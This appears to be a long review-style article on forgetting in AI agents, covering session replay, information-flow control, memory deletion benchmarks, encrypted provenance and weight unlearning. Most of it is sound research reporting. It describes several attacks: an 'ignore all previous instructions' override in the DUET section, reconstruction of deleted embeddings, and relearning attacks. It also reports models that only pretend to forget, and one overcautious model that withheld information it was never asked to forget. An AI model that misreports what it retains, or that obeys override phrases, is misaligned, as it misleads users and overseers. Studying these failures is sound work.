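The software needs a provenance record, a log of which stored items came from which earlier ones, to find the starting point. Yao and colleagues' program looks up where the secret first entered, restores the latest saved point before that, and reruns the later steps with the secret removed from the observations. It uses recorded replies for tools that only read, or reruns those tools on a saved copy of the environment. If a tool has real effects, the program simulates the call and checks the call's identifier, so that a replay does not, for example, send a second payment.

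If the company isn't sure when the secret entered, it should replay from an earlier turn. Replaying from turn 70 takes ten more steps but gives an equally exact result, while replaying from turn 81 leaves the secret in place. The company should also revoke the vault permission before the replay. An agent that has lost the code but still has the task will probably look for the code again, and it will find it if the replay gives it a live connection to the vault.

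### Testing the remedies against each other

Yao and colleagues compared replay with simpler methods in 280 sessions adapted from three public collections of agent tasks. In 100 sessions the secret was a personal fact from the agent's memory, and in another 100 it was an identifier in a tool's reply. The other 80 involved office work, messaging, banking and travel. In each session, the agent did some work before it saw the secret, then used the secret in at least one answer and often in a summary or plan.

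The researchers copied the resulting state and applied each method to its own copy. They then gave the agent a new task, such as making an appointment near the user's home, and counted a leak if the secret appeared in its answer, a tool call or a note it saved. The main model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

In a harder test, they put six probes to the same state in 90 of these situations, 30 from each collection. In some probes they asked for the secret directly, and in others they asked the agent to list what it knew or complete a sentence. A third test measured behavior. A user expressed a preference against one of two nearly equivalent providers and then withdrew it, and the researchers recorded how often the agent still picked the other one. They used 30 such preferences and presented the providers in both orders.

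| Method | Leaked during a task | Leaked under at least one of six probes | Still avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | not reported | 100% |
| Instruct the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the source, keep derived copies | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Remove the secret's exact wording throughout | 0% | not reported | 100% |
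| Replay from before the secret | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Rerun the whole session without the secret | 0% | 0% | 32% |

The ranges cover the three collections of tasks. Deleting the memory record made no difference, because the session already contained the secret in its answers, plans and cached computation. Ordinary agent products offer this same method, so pressing "delete" in the middle of a session may have no effect until the session ends.

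Removing the source did better but left the summaries and plans that the agent had made from it. This method leaked nothing when the agent had not yet derived anything, but it leaked in 33 to 97 percent of sessions once the agent had produced an answer, a plan and a summary. In the provider test, the agent avoided the provider 80 percent of the time after the source was removed, compared with 32 percent for an agent that had never received the preference. The withdrawn preference therefore accounted for about 48 percentage points.

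The agent never stated the preference under any method in the provider test, so a search for the forbidden words would have passed every method. Deleting the exact wording everywhere also failed, because the agent had paraphrased the preference in its notes. When the researchers added the provider's name to the list of words to delete, the rate fell to 35 percent, close to that of a clean agent. Deleting the exact string may work well for a twelve-digit code, which an agent can hardly paraphrase, but it probably won't for a price list, because a phrase like "the cheapest supplier we have" contains none of the prices.

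The researchers also tried cutting only the secret out of the cached computation. The agent still leaked it in 13 to 93 percent of sessions, because the model had computed the numbers for the surrounding text while attending to the secret. The cut also damaged the cache, and the agent's actions differed more from a clean agent's than if the researchers had done nothing. A provider that reuses its cache only for an identical opening avoids this problem, but it would still reprocess the agent's own summary, which contains the secret.

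Deleting the secret and everything derived from it stopped the leaks without any replay. But the agent then lacked answers and plans that a clean agent would have had, so it acted differently. That loss is reasonable when an account code must be removed quickly, although the result falls short of counterfactual forgetting.

Replay matched a rerun of the whole session on every measure. With the same random seeds, the two produced identical text in all 450 samples. With different seeds, the researchers could not detect a difference, though they acknowledge that this does not prove there is none.

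Replay needed 133 tokens, or fragments of text, of new computation on average, compared with 1,235 for a full rerun. Most of that saving came from reusing the clean beginning, which ordinary caching also does, and a rerun with caching needed only 202 tokens. The rest came from the half of the later turns that were unrelated to the secret. The software could feed these back in as text, which is faster than having the model write them again. This requires knowing which turns are independent of the secret, and the researchers' test system had that information from the start. Two other small models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, also leaked nothing after replay, with roughly threefold to fourfold savings.

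### Asking the model to forget

Telling an agent to forget a secret is easy, but it didn't work in these tests. In all 90 situations, at least one of the six probes got the agent to reveal the secret. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough in 87 to 100 percent of them. The instruction had seemed to work on the office and banking tasks, where nothing leaked, but only because the follow-up task gave the agent no reason to mention the secret. If the user writes out the code that the agent is supposed to forget, the instruction itself adds another copy of it.

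Larger models follow such instructions better when the question is direct. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether models could ignore what they had learned in training about events after a chosen date. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5 percent of direct factual questions, but on only 19.2 percent of questions where the later event mattered indirectly. In one example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 had to predict the year of the Tokyo Olympics. A model that knew nothing after 2018 would say 2020, as planned, but these models tended to say 2021, when the games took place after the pandemic delayed them.

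Using the account code from the vault is like answering a direct question, because the agent either types the digits or doesn't. The price list is like the Olympics example, because it can affect the agent's opening offer without appearing in it.

Models that reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 percent of them and OpenAI's o3 on about 51 percent. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved results further with prompts based on recall, with the largest gains again on indirect questions. Today's strongest models may well do better. But a model that uses reasoning to answer as if it were 2020 works out what it would have believed without the pandemic, and it still knows about the pandemic when it finishes.

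*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) looked at what happens inside models that suppress a fact on request. When a marker around the word "Paris" told a model to suppress it, the model was asked to name three cities with famous landmarks, and it described Rome and New York but left out the third. The models still worked out the suppressed answers internally and withheld them only in the last layer. The paper describes this as pretending to forget. These models were older and smaller, but the finding fits the results with the six probes, where a different question got the model to reveal the secret.

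*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, a benchmark of about 2,000 multi-turn conversations in which a model must disregard some of the information in its context and keep using the rest. Advanced models did well when there was nothing to disregard and struggled considerably when there was. A better memory did not make a model better at forgetting, so a company can't choose a model that forgets well by looking at how well it remembers. The effect of longer contexts varied by scenario.

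Old information can cause errors even when it doesn't need to be secret. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a stream of updates to the same items and then had to give only the latest values. Those values came right before the question, but accuracy still fell steadily toward zero as the number of earlier updates grew. The wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. Telling the models to ignore earlier input helped only a little. An agent that has seen several successive codes for one account might therefore submit an expired one, so there is good reason to remove old codes from its context after rotation.

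### Controlling where the secret can go

Information-flow control lets the agent keep the secret but restricts what can leave the session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches labels to data. A label can list the people who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES checks that every recipient is allowed to read it.

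Because the software can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's output, it gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. Yao and colleagues make the same cautious assumption, treating every state after the secret as affected. In a simple system, one confidential record can therefore restrict everything the agent sends for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids much of this by keeping such records outside the context and giving the model a reference to them, but it must do this before the model reads them.

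Yao and colleagues tested a system of this type on sessions where the agent had already read the secret. The system blocked the secret in tool arguments such as addresses and account numbers, but the secret still leaked through ordinary text in 92 to 100 percent of sessions, about as often as with no protection. When the researchers added replay, the leaks stopped.

Their version checked only identifiers, so the result does not show how well a stricter policy would work. A company could apply the check to every outgoing message, but an agent that had read one confidential record might then be unable to write to most of its usual contacts. Even FIDES stops only direct flows of data. If the agent reads the supplier's prices and then orders elsewhere, an observer can learn something about the prices from the order alone.

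Flow control doesn't remove the secret from the session, but it can keep a later replay useful. Replay can't recall messages the agent has already sent, and hours may pass before anyone notices that the agent has read something it shouldn't have. If flow control stops most messages containing the secret during those hours, the company has far less to clean up outside the session when it rewinds the agent.

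### Where replay falls short

The step count follows from the definitions and holds for a model of any size. The experiments covered only short sessions with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models may obey an instruction to forget more reliably. They may also draw subtler conclusions from a secret, which would make it harder to clean a session by deleting words. The test software also labeled each item with its sources perfectly, while a company would have to build such a record into its own systems before it needed one.

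The proof assumes that running the same step twice gives the same result, which hosted models do not guarantee. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), their outputs vary even at the setting that should remove randomness, although a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation mainly to servers grouping requests into batches of changing size. The lab's corrected software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but cut throughput by about 61.5 percent.

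Most companies probably don't need this precision for forgetting. If the replayed agent never receives the secret, random variation in its wording can't bring the secret back. The company gets one of the sessions that an agent without the secret might have had, though it can't prove that it got the right one.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee excludes effects outside the session. Say the agent paid the supplier at turn 90 and the company rewinds it to turn 79. The payment stands, but the agent no longer knows about it and may well pay again. The company has to tell the agent that the invoice is settled without revealing the code. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's commitments to the outside world must remain traceable to the stored information that authorized them. If the company erases the whole session, it may have nothing left to explain a payment in its accounts, so it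 should keep a record that the agent cannot open.

A replay also can't reproduce what people would have said. In the original session, the agent read the price list at turn 80 and proposed an opening offer of $9,200 at turn 85, and a manager replied, "Fine, but go a little lower." The replayed agent has not seen the prices and proposes $10,000. Nobody can know what the manager would have said to that. If the software reuses her original reply, the agent gets an answer to a different proposal and perhaps a hint about the prices. The company can ask her again, but she may remember the first conversation. Replay therefore works better for long stretches of tool use than for sessions in which people respond at every turn.

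Even after an exact replay, the agent may still be able to work out the secret from other evidence. If it read in an email at turn 30 that this supplier was ten percent cheaper than its main competitor, the replayed agent still knows that, just as an agent that had never opened the price list would. The replay meets the standard of counterfactual forgetting, but the agent may still have a fair idea of the prices.

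## Deleting information from long-term memory

A company can replay a session because sessions are short, but an agent's long-term memory may hold notes from hundreds of them. If the agent read the supplier's price list in March and somebody objects in September, a replay would mean redoing six months of work. Deleting only the notes that contain the prices would take much less work. But the company would first have to find those notes, which is harder because the agent wrote most of them in its own words.

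### How one fact becomes several copies

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe the cycle that memory software for agents follows. New messages arrive, and the software searches for related memories. It shows both to a language model, which writes new memories, such as a list of facts or a summary of the session. The software indexes these so that later searches can find them. Memories therefore give rise to further memories, and each stage can leave another copy. Suppose the agent learns that a supplier charges $40 a unit:

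| Stage | What happens | Copy it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The software saves the message that quotes the price | The original record |
| Summarise | The model extracts facts and sums up the day's work | A fact and a summary, both with the price |
| Index | The software turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | An embedding of every record above |
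| Retrieve | A search brings the summary into a later session, where the model writes a profile of the supplier | A profile that draws on the summary |
| Answer | The agent tells a manager that this supplier is cheap | A saved reply, which enters the cycle as a new message |

In one experiment, a small model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. The researchers had planted 35 secrets in the messages, such as the code to an apartment door, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into its memories. A larger model, which processed more conversations, copied 60 of 71.

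Deleting a record can also leave its contents on the disk. Databases often mark a deleted row as free space and overwrite it later. Some indexes only hide a deleted embedding (soft deletion). *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an attacker can turn these hidden embeddings back into text. A single pass of the reconstruction program took about 31 milliseconds per record and reached 98 percent of the best quality the program achieved. Backups keep copies of deleted records. Ameur and colleagues also found that mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, wrote the old text to a history table when it deleted a record.

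The agent does not normally search free disk space or history tables, so these leftovers matter mainly if somebody steals the files. Facts and summaries are a more immediate problem because the agent will read them again. Some systems imitate human forgetting by ranking a memory lower the longer it goes unused. This reduces clutter in search results, but Ding and colleagues point out that the memory is still in the store and the right query will retrieve it.

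### Why deleting the matching messages fails

In August 2026, Ohrimenko told Google's Gemini that she lived in Paris. She then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether she could swim there and which museums to visit. Afterward she deleted her statement, the question about the river and Gemini's replies to both, which removed every mention of Paris from the conversation. In the remaining replies, Gemini advised against swimming in the Seine and recommended the Louvre. When she asked Gemini to state her preferred city in a paragraph for a job application, it named Paris.

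A search for "Paris" would have found nothing more to delete. Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by how the model produced each message, not by what the message contains. Let context(*m*′) be the set of messages that the model received when it wrote *m*′. The messages that depend on *m* are then

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every *m*′ that had *m* in its context.

Dep(*m*) is defined recursively. It includes *m*, every reply the model wrote with *m* in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on. A deletion is correct if it removes everything in Dep(*m*) and nothing else.

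Suppose a conversation has eight messages, with the user writing the odd-numbered ones and the model replying to each. Message 1 gives the user's city. The model's context includes message 1 when it writes replies 2, 4 and 8, but only message 5 when it writes reply 6. Deleting message 1 therefore means also deleting replies 2, 4 and 8, because they may reveal the city. Reply 6 and the user's other questions can stay.

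Showing the model only recent messages does not help. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model saw only the last five messages. By reply 8, it could no longer see message 1, but it still revealed the city because it could see reply 4, which it had written while message 1 was in view.

The rule will delete some messages that did not draw on the deleted information. For example, a model may have had the user's city in its context while it answered a question about tax law. Ohrimenko accepts this because the city could have influenced any reply the model wrote with it in context. For less sensitive applications, she suggests following the chain for only a step or two, or analysing which messages influenced a reply most and keeping replies that the deleted message barely affected.

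### What chatbots let their users delete

None of the three products Ohrimenko tested followed dependencies in this way. ChatGPT let users delete a whole conversation or an item from its summary of what it knew about them, but not an individual message. When a user shared a fact and asked ChatGPT to forget it, the fact came back in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot let users delete conversations and individual "saved memories". When a user removed a saved memory and asked Copilot to forget the fact, Copilot replied that it would not retain it but referred to it later, because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini gave users the finest control by letting them delete individual prompts, but the Paris conversation shows that this achieved little.

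These single demonstrations show that a user cannot rely on a chatbot's claim to have forgotten something, though they do not show how often each product fails. Deleting the whole conversation and every summary made from it is safer, but the user then loses the other information in them.

### Deleting everything that depended on a message

Ohrimenko also built DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model and applies her definition. It keeps all messages in a database. For each new question, it selects up to five earlier messages with a similar meaning and gives the model only those. It then records an arrow from each message in the context to the model's reply. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the arrows from it and removes everything they lead to.

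The small context limits how much has to be deleted. In an ordinary chat, the model's input for each reply includes at least the previous exchange. Each reply therefore depends on the one before it, so a strict deletion of the first message would also require deleting all the model's later replies.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts, and asked it to delete one fact per person. Before the deletion, it answered every question about those facts correctly. Afterward it answered 2.5 percent correctly, close to the 1 or 2 percent that a model with no memory got by guessing. It still answered essentially every question about the facts it was meant to keep. A model that kept the full conversation and was only told to forget answered at least 96 percent of the questions about the deleted facts. In a second test, on fictional authors, one such model's accuracy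 rose from 89 to 95 percent after the requests to forget, possibly because each request repeated the fact.

Deleting by similarity of meaning worked less well. After a moderately broad search on 20 of the invented people, the model could still answer questions about 9 percent of the deleted facts and had lost 14 percent of the facts it should have kept. When the search was broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate, the model kept only about a quarter of those facts.

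DeLLM sometimes lacks a message required to answer a question. On a set of fairly short conversations, it answered 79 percent of questions, while the same model with the full history answered 84 percent. On the fictional authors, where the history was longer, DeLLM answered 89 percent and the model with the full history answered 68 percent, presumably because DeLLM's input contained less irrelevant text.

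### Asking an agent to forget

DeLLM treats deletion as a command to its database, but many memory systems rely on the model to notice when a user wants something forgotten. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested how well this works with a benchmark called BEMULA. It has 50 simulated conversations of up to 3,500 turns, in which users make 135 requests to forget something. Some requests cover a single fact, while others cover a whole subject, such as finance, or everything from a particular month.

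Each conversation has a control version, identical except that small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it knew the fact in the control version, since otherwise a system that never stored anything would get full marks. The researchers asked for each fact directly and in five indirect ways, such as suggesting an answer and asking whether it was correct. They also asked about three unrelated facts in each conversation and checked whether the system could still learn new facts of the same kind.

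The study tested six memory systems with up to three language models each. To pass a request, a system had to correctly answer every question about it and the three questions about unrelated facts. No combination of system and model passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent), and most passed none.

This test is severe because one slip on any question fails the whole request. A request also fails if a roundabout question doesn't draw out the fact even in the control version, perhaps because the model refuses all questions phrased that way. Scores on individual questions were higher but still poor. LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the best overall result for a memory system, correctly treated the fact as unavailable on 41 percent of the direct questions and withstood 36 percent of the roundabout ones.

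Most of the systems left the fact where a question could still retrieve it. Mem0, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, recalled 90 percent of the facts in the control conversations but forgot fewer than 9 percent on request. When it failed to forget a fact, it usually repeated it word for word. When a user asked to replace an old fact with a new one, systems running on the two stronger models mostly gave the new one, but indirect questions could usually still retrieve the old one. That would do little harm if the old fact were an account code the company had already changed, but it could do a lot if it were the former address of somebody in hiding.

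Other systems removed or withheld too much. On GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem forgot more than Mem0 did, but it answered only 20 percent of the questions about unrelated facts. This was partly because of poor storage, since LangMem retained only half of the target facts even in the control conversations. It also deleted one user's street address without being asked. Models that had the whole conversation in their context could not delete anything, but one of them became so cautious that it often claimed not to have information that the user had never asked it to forget.

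Xie and colleagues sent every request to forget as an ordinary chat message and never called a system's delete function. Several systems could not act on such a message. The simplest one stored the request with everything else the user had said, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. LangMem can remove notes during a conversation, but the researchers had to switch that feature on. The results are therefore a good reason not to rely on asking an agent to forget, but they do not measure how well direct deletion by an administrator would work.

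### Deleting the records directly

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested direct deletion. Their software gave an agent a made-up code, combined the agent's records into a summary, deleted the record that contained the code and checked that it was gone. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. The researchers then asked each agent one question, "What is my …?", followed by a description of the code.

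Qwen2.5, a model with seven billion parameters, gave the exact code in 68 percent of 200 cases and in 64 percent of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of codes and wording. Agents that had never received a code did not produce one in any of the 400 matched cases, so the others were not guessing. When the software kept only individual records and made no summary, the model recovered nothing after deletion.

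The 68 percent combines two very different results. In 150 of the first 200 cases, a record had stated the code in full, and the model recovered 136 of these codes. In the other 50 cases, the code had been spread over several records, and the model recovered none.

In another experiment, splitting codes into pieces did not protect them. Each code had three parts, a region, a word and a number, which the memory held in separate, labelled records. The rule for joining them was public, and three small models reconstructed between 62 and 99 percent of the codes exactly. An administrator who searched this memory for a full code would have found nothing and might have declared it clean. When the number was missing, the models never produced a full code but usually revealed the other two parts.

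Saleh and colleagues then had the software remove every summary that listed the deleted record as a source and rebuild it from the remaining records. After that, the models recovered nothing. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the code again did not prevent recovery, because the summary already contained the code.

The study also found that a badly designed test can hide a leak. Two of the models scored zero when the instructions asked for the answer in one format and the scoring program looked for another. Yet their replies contained the code in about three quarters of those cases. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have approved both models.

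An earlier study, *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found less leakage after deletion. The researchers hid tokens such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories and had a model summarize the key facts of each session. Deleting only the original messages left about 20 percent of the tokens recoverable, no better than deleting nothing. The researchers then tried three methods that also covered the summaries: rewriting them from cleaned text, removing the token from every copy, and replacing it with a redaction mark. Each method left no tokens recoverable. This part of the study covered only 50 chat histories, but the result was the same with two models.

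The gap between 20 percent and two thirds probably comes mostly from the summaries. Those in AfterDeleteBench repeated the records word for word, whereas in Chen and colleagues' study a model wrote the summaries and often left out the token, so many tokens were gone before anyone requested a deletion. Condensing memory this way cut the share of tokens an attacker could extract by about 60 percent, but it barely affected facts that a model can paraphrase. For example, a summary may well drop a twelve-digit account code and still record that the supplier is cheap.

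Both studies reduced leakage to zero under favourable conditions. The secrets were exact strings, so Chen and colleagues' software could find every copy with a text search. Both studies also counted a leak only when the agent reproduced the string exactly. An agent asked to forget an illness would have to delete more than exact matches, because it may have written "sees a specialist every month" without naming the illness. Saleh and colleagues also had a complete provenance record, because their own software made each summary and listed its sources. If a summary's list had omitted the deleted record, that summary would have stayed in memory.

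### What a complete record costs

Ameur and colleagues measured what happens when the provenance record has gaps. One version of their software listed everything the model had seen as a source of the memory it wrote. Another listed only the three items most similar to the memory, a reasonable guess at what the model used. After a deletion based on the complete list, the researchers could recover none of the 71 secrets they had given the larger model. With the shorter list, the subject of 13 secrets was still readable because the software had missed some summaries that mentioned them.

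They also used the complete list to make copies unreadable without having to find them. Their system, Linera, encrypts every memory. The key for a memory *d* is

*k*(*d*) = *H*(*k*(*p*₁), …, *k*(*pₘ*), *r*(*d*)),

where *p*₁ to *pₘ* are the memories and messages the model saw when it wrote *d*, *r*(*d*) is a value that the system derives from its master key for *d* alone, and *H* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. An original message has no sources, so its key comes straight from the master key. To forget a message, Linera changes the master key so that it can still produce every other value but never again that one. Without the message's key, nobody can compute the key of any summary based on it, or of any profile based on the summary. Old backups become unreadable too.

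The researchers then simulated a thief who has every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, they recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. When each memory had its own unrelated key, they still recovered 67, because the model's copies still had working keys. With Linera, they recovered none. Linera can't help if somebody copied the readable text before the deletion, if the user repeated the secret in another message, or if the model learned it in training and can write it into memory again.

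The drawback is how much else disappears. If users delete a random fraction *p* of all messages, a memory that draws on *f* messages survives with probability

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

When users delete 1 percent of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, but one based on 180 has only a 16 percent chance. Summaries easily accumulate that many sources, because the model reads earlier summaries when it writes a new one, and the new summary inherits their sources. In the experiment with the larger model, memories had about 180 sources on average, and deleting 1 percent of messages erased 73 percent of the memories. This is somewhat less than the average would suggest, because some memories had far fewer sources.

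When the model instead extracted facts from four messages at a time, without seeing earlier memories, the same deletions erased only 3.8 percent. In a smaller test with another model, this method also gave better answers before any deletions. However, it made the larger model copy more secrets, 68 of the 71 instead of 60, so a complete provenance record is even more important with this method.

A company that already has long summaries can have the model rewrite the deleted ones from the messages that remain. The agent's score on questions it should still have been able to answer fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletions, and rewriting the summaries brought it back to 27.9. Rewriting requires an extra model call for each affected session, and it is only possible if the company has kept the original messages.

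### Facts that follow from other facts

A provenance record shows which texts the model used to write a memory, but not what the memory implies. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, give the example of a company that deletes one employee's salary band from its records. The company pays by title and level, and two colleagues in the same team share the employee's title and level, so anyone who looks at their rows can work out the missing value, even if every trace of the deleted entry has been erased from the disk. A search for records that depend on the deleted entry would miss the colleagues' rows, because they did not come from it.

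The company could also delete some of the supporting facts, such as the employee's team and title. But it might have to delete a lot to rule out every way of inferring the salary, and the gaps can reveal information too. Suppose that team and title predict salary only in the higher pay bands, so the software blanks them only for employees in those bands. Anyone who sees the blanks then knows that the salary is high.

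Chakraborty and colleagues suggest the more modest goal that nobody should be able to infer more about the value than they could before the company stored it. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) similarly requires a deletion to have essentially the same effect as if the user had never sent the data. Both goals are close to counterfactual forgetting, which lets an agent keep whatever it would have known anyway.

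A user who asks an assistant to forget where they live presumably does not want it to work out the answer from another message, such as "I usually run next to the Seine". DeLLM would keep that message, because the user wrote it without any input from the model. *MemCut* (2026) tests methods for finding and deleting such supporting messages after the message that disclosed the fact, and everything derived from it, have been deleted. One method retrieves the 20 most relevant messages and deletes the top ten, which is enough in principle because no fact in the tests had more than ten supporting messages. It can still fail if the search misses a supporting message or ranks it below the top ten. It also deletes unrelated messages when a fact has fewer than ten supporting ones.

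BEMULA includes 13 requests of this kind, too few to compare systems reliably. In one, the user asks the assistant to forget how long they have lived in their home. They never stated this, but the assistant can work it out from their address and the date they moved in. A system can pass either by deleting those facts or by keeping them and declining to draw the conclusion. Keeping them preserves more of the memory, but the agent could still infer the answer at any time, so the user is relying on it to obey an instruction.

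An agent may be able to infer a fact again after it has been deleted. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that new data or a better model can make a deleted value easier to guess. Even if the company removes the price list and every note that hints at the price, the agent may still learn it from the supplier's next invoice.

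## Removing knowledge from model weights

The agent may also reproduce the price from its model's weights if the company has trained that model on transcripts in which the agent read the price list. Emptying the memory store does not change the weights.

### How a session reaches the weights

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents store what they learn as text from one session to the next, so an agent can work for months on the same weights. Something it has read reaches the weights only if somebody trains the model on it.

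In 2026, whether a model's maker might train on a company's information depends mostly on the type of account. OpenAI trains on data sent through its programming interface only if the customer opts in, but that rule does not cover consumer accounts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic may train on consumer conversations, depending on a privacy setting. An employee who pastes the price list into a personal chatbot account may therefore expose it to training, even though the company's own agent does not.

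The company might also fine-tune a model (train it further) on its agents' transcripts to make it better at purchasing. Some companies retrain their models constantly. In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor announced that it was training its edit-suggestion model on users' reactions and releasing new versions throughout the day. Large general-purpose models seem to change much less often.

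A model trained on a transcript may not be able to recite it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), reports that models memorize personal details especially often when these are rare or repeated in the data. An account code that appears in every monthly payment run is therefore a bigger worry than one that appears once. The price list could also affect the model's behavior without being memorized. If the company rewards the model for successful negotiations, the model may learn to open at $9,200 with this supplier and still be unable to reproduce any of the list.

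Training often happens long after the session. If the company deletes the prices from the agent's memory in September but trains a model in December on all of the year's transcripts, that model may be able to reproduce the prices. Removing the March transcripts from the training set beforehand takes far less work than any of the remedies that follow.

### Retraining without the secret

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of unlearning, which amounts to counterfactual forgetting applied to the weights instead of a session. Let *D* be the training data without the secret and *D*′ the same data with it. A method unlearns the secret exactly if training on *D*′ and then applying the method produces the same distribution of models as training on *D*. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on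 identical data give different weights.

Training also resembles a session in that each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced. Every update after the secret entered may therefore depend on it, and nobody knows how to subtract one document's influence from the result. The company can retrain from a copy of the weights saved before the secret entered. If it has no such copy, it must start over, which can be prohibitively expensive for a large language model.

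Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the retraining needed with a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The company divides its data into separate shards and trains one model on each. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote. Each document influences only the model trained on its shard, so the company can remove a document by retraining that one model. The company also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each slice, so it can restart from the copy saved just before the slice containing the document.

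With 20 shards, a single request affects one model in 20. If *K* requests fall at random on *S* shards, the share of models that the company should expect to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*.

When the training data is split into 20 shards, 8 random deletion requests affect 34 percent of the shards on average, and 60 requests affect 95 percent. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

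In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data removed most of that accuracy loss, but the other data must then contain nothing the company might later have to delete.

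A company that knows what it may have to remove can group that data instead of assigning it to shards at random. If it puts all transcripts about one supplier in the same shard, it can honour that supplier's request by retraining one model, however many transcripts there are. For language models, the bigger difficulty is that each shard needs its own model. More shards reduce the retraining needed for each deletion, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for removing training data, points out that they also leave the company with more models to train and maintain. Twenty language models, each trained on a twentieth of the data and all run on every question, would be a poor substitute for one good model.

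### Training a model not to give the answer

Most research on unlearning in language models aims at approximate unlearning, in which engineers adjust the finished model instead of retraining it from scratch. They prepare a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

The simplest approach reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step makes the unwanted answers less likely. Left unchecked, it can keep pushing long after the answers have gone and ruin the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average over the forget set of

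(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β),

where β is a positive number that engineers choose. At the start *r* is 1, and the push has a strength of 1. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the strength has dropped to about 0.24 by the time the whole answer is half a billion times less likely than before. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words. Engineers usually add ordinary training on the retain set.

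NPO works on the model's outputs. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead works on its activations, the numbers that the model computes for each fragment of text on the way to an answer. Engineers pick a layer and a random direction **u**. For every fragment *t* in the forget set, they train the model to reduce

‖**h**(*t*) − *c***u**‖²,

where **h**(*t*) is the list of activations at that layer and *c* sets how large the target is. A second term penalizes any change in the activations for texts in the retain set. When a question touches the forbidden subject, the later layers receive something close to noise and have little to build an answer from.

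Changing a model's weights holds up better than giving it an instruction. *DUET* (2026) used a prompt to stop a model from answering questions about Harry Potter, then trained a second version to behave the same way without the prompt. It then told both to ignore all previous instructions. The prompted model's score on the forbidden questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to an unmodified model's 40, while the trained version's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3.

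### The relearning test

After unlearning, a model may no longer give an answer but still have most of what it needs to produce it. Researchers use a relearning test to check for this. They train the unlearned model briefly on related data and see whether the knowledge returns.

If researchers tested whether facts had been removed by training the model on those same facts, they could not tell whether the model had recovered them or learned them anew. Deeb and Roger solved this problem in 2024 by splitting the facts into two groups. Suppose a company removes 100 unrelated supplier prices from a model, then trains the model on 80 of them and asks about the other 20. The 80 prices contain no information about the 20, so if the model now gets the 20 right, they must have been in the weights all along. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that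 the methods available in 2024 failed, with recovery rates above 88 percent.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations. These vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly moves the activations along the few dominant directions, and that relearning moves them straight back, often by more than 90 percent. In their simplified model of the process, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction after *T* steps is roughly

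1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Training on 80 prices therefore quickly repairs whatever all 100 had in common, and the 20 untouched prices become readable again.

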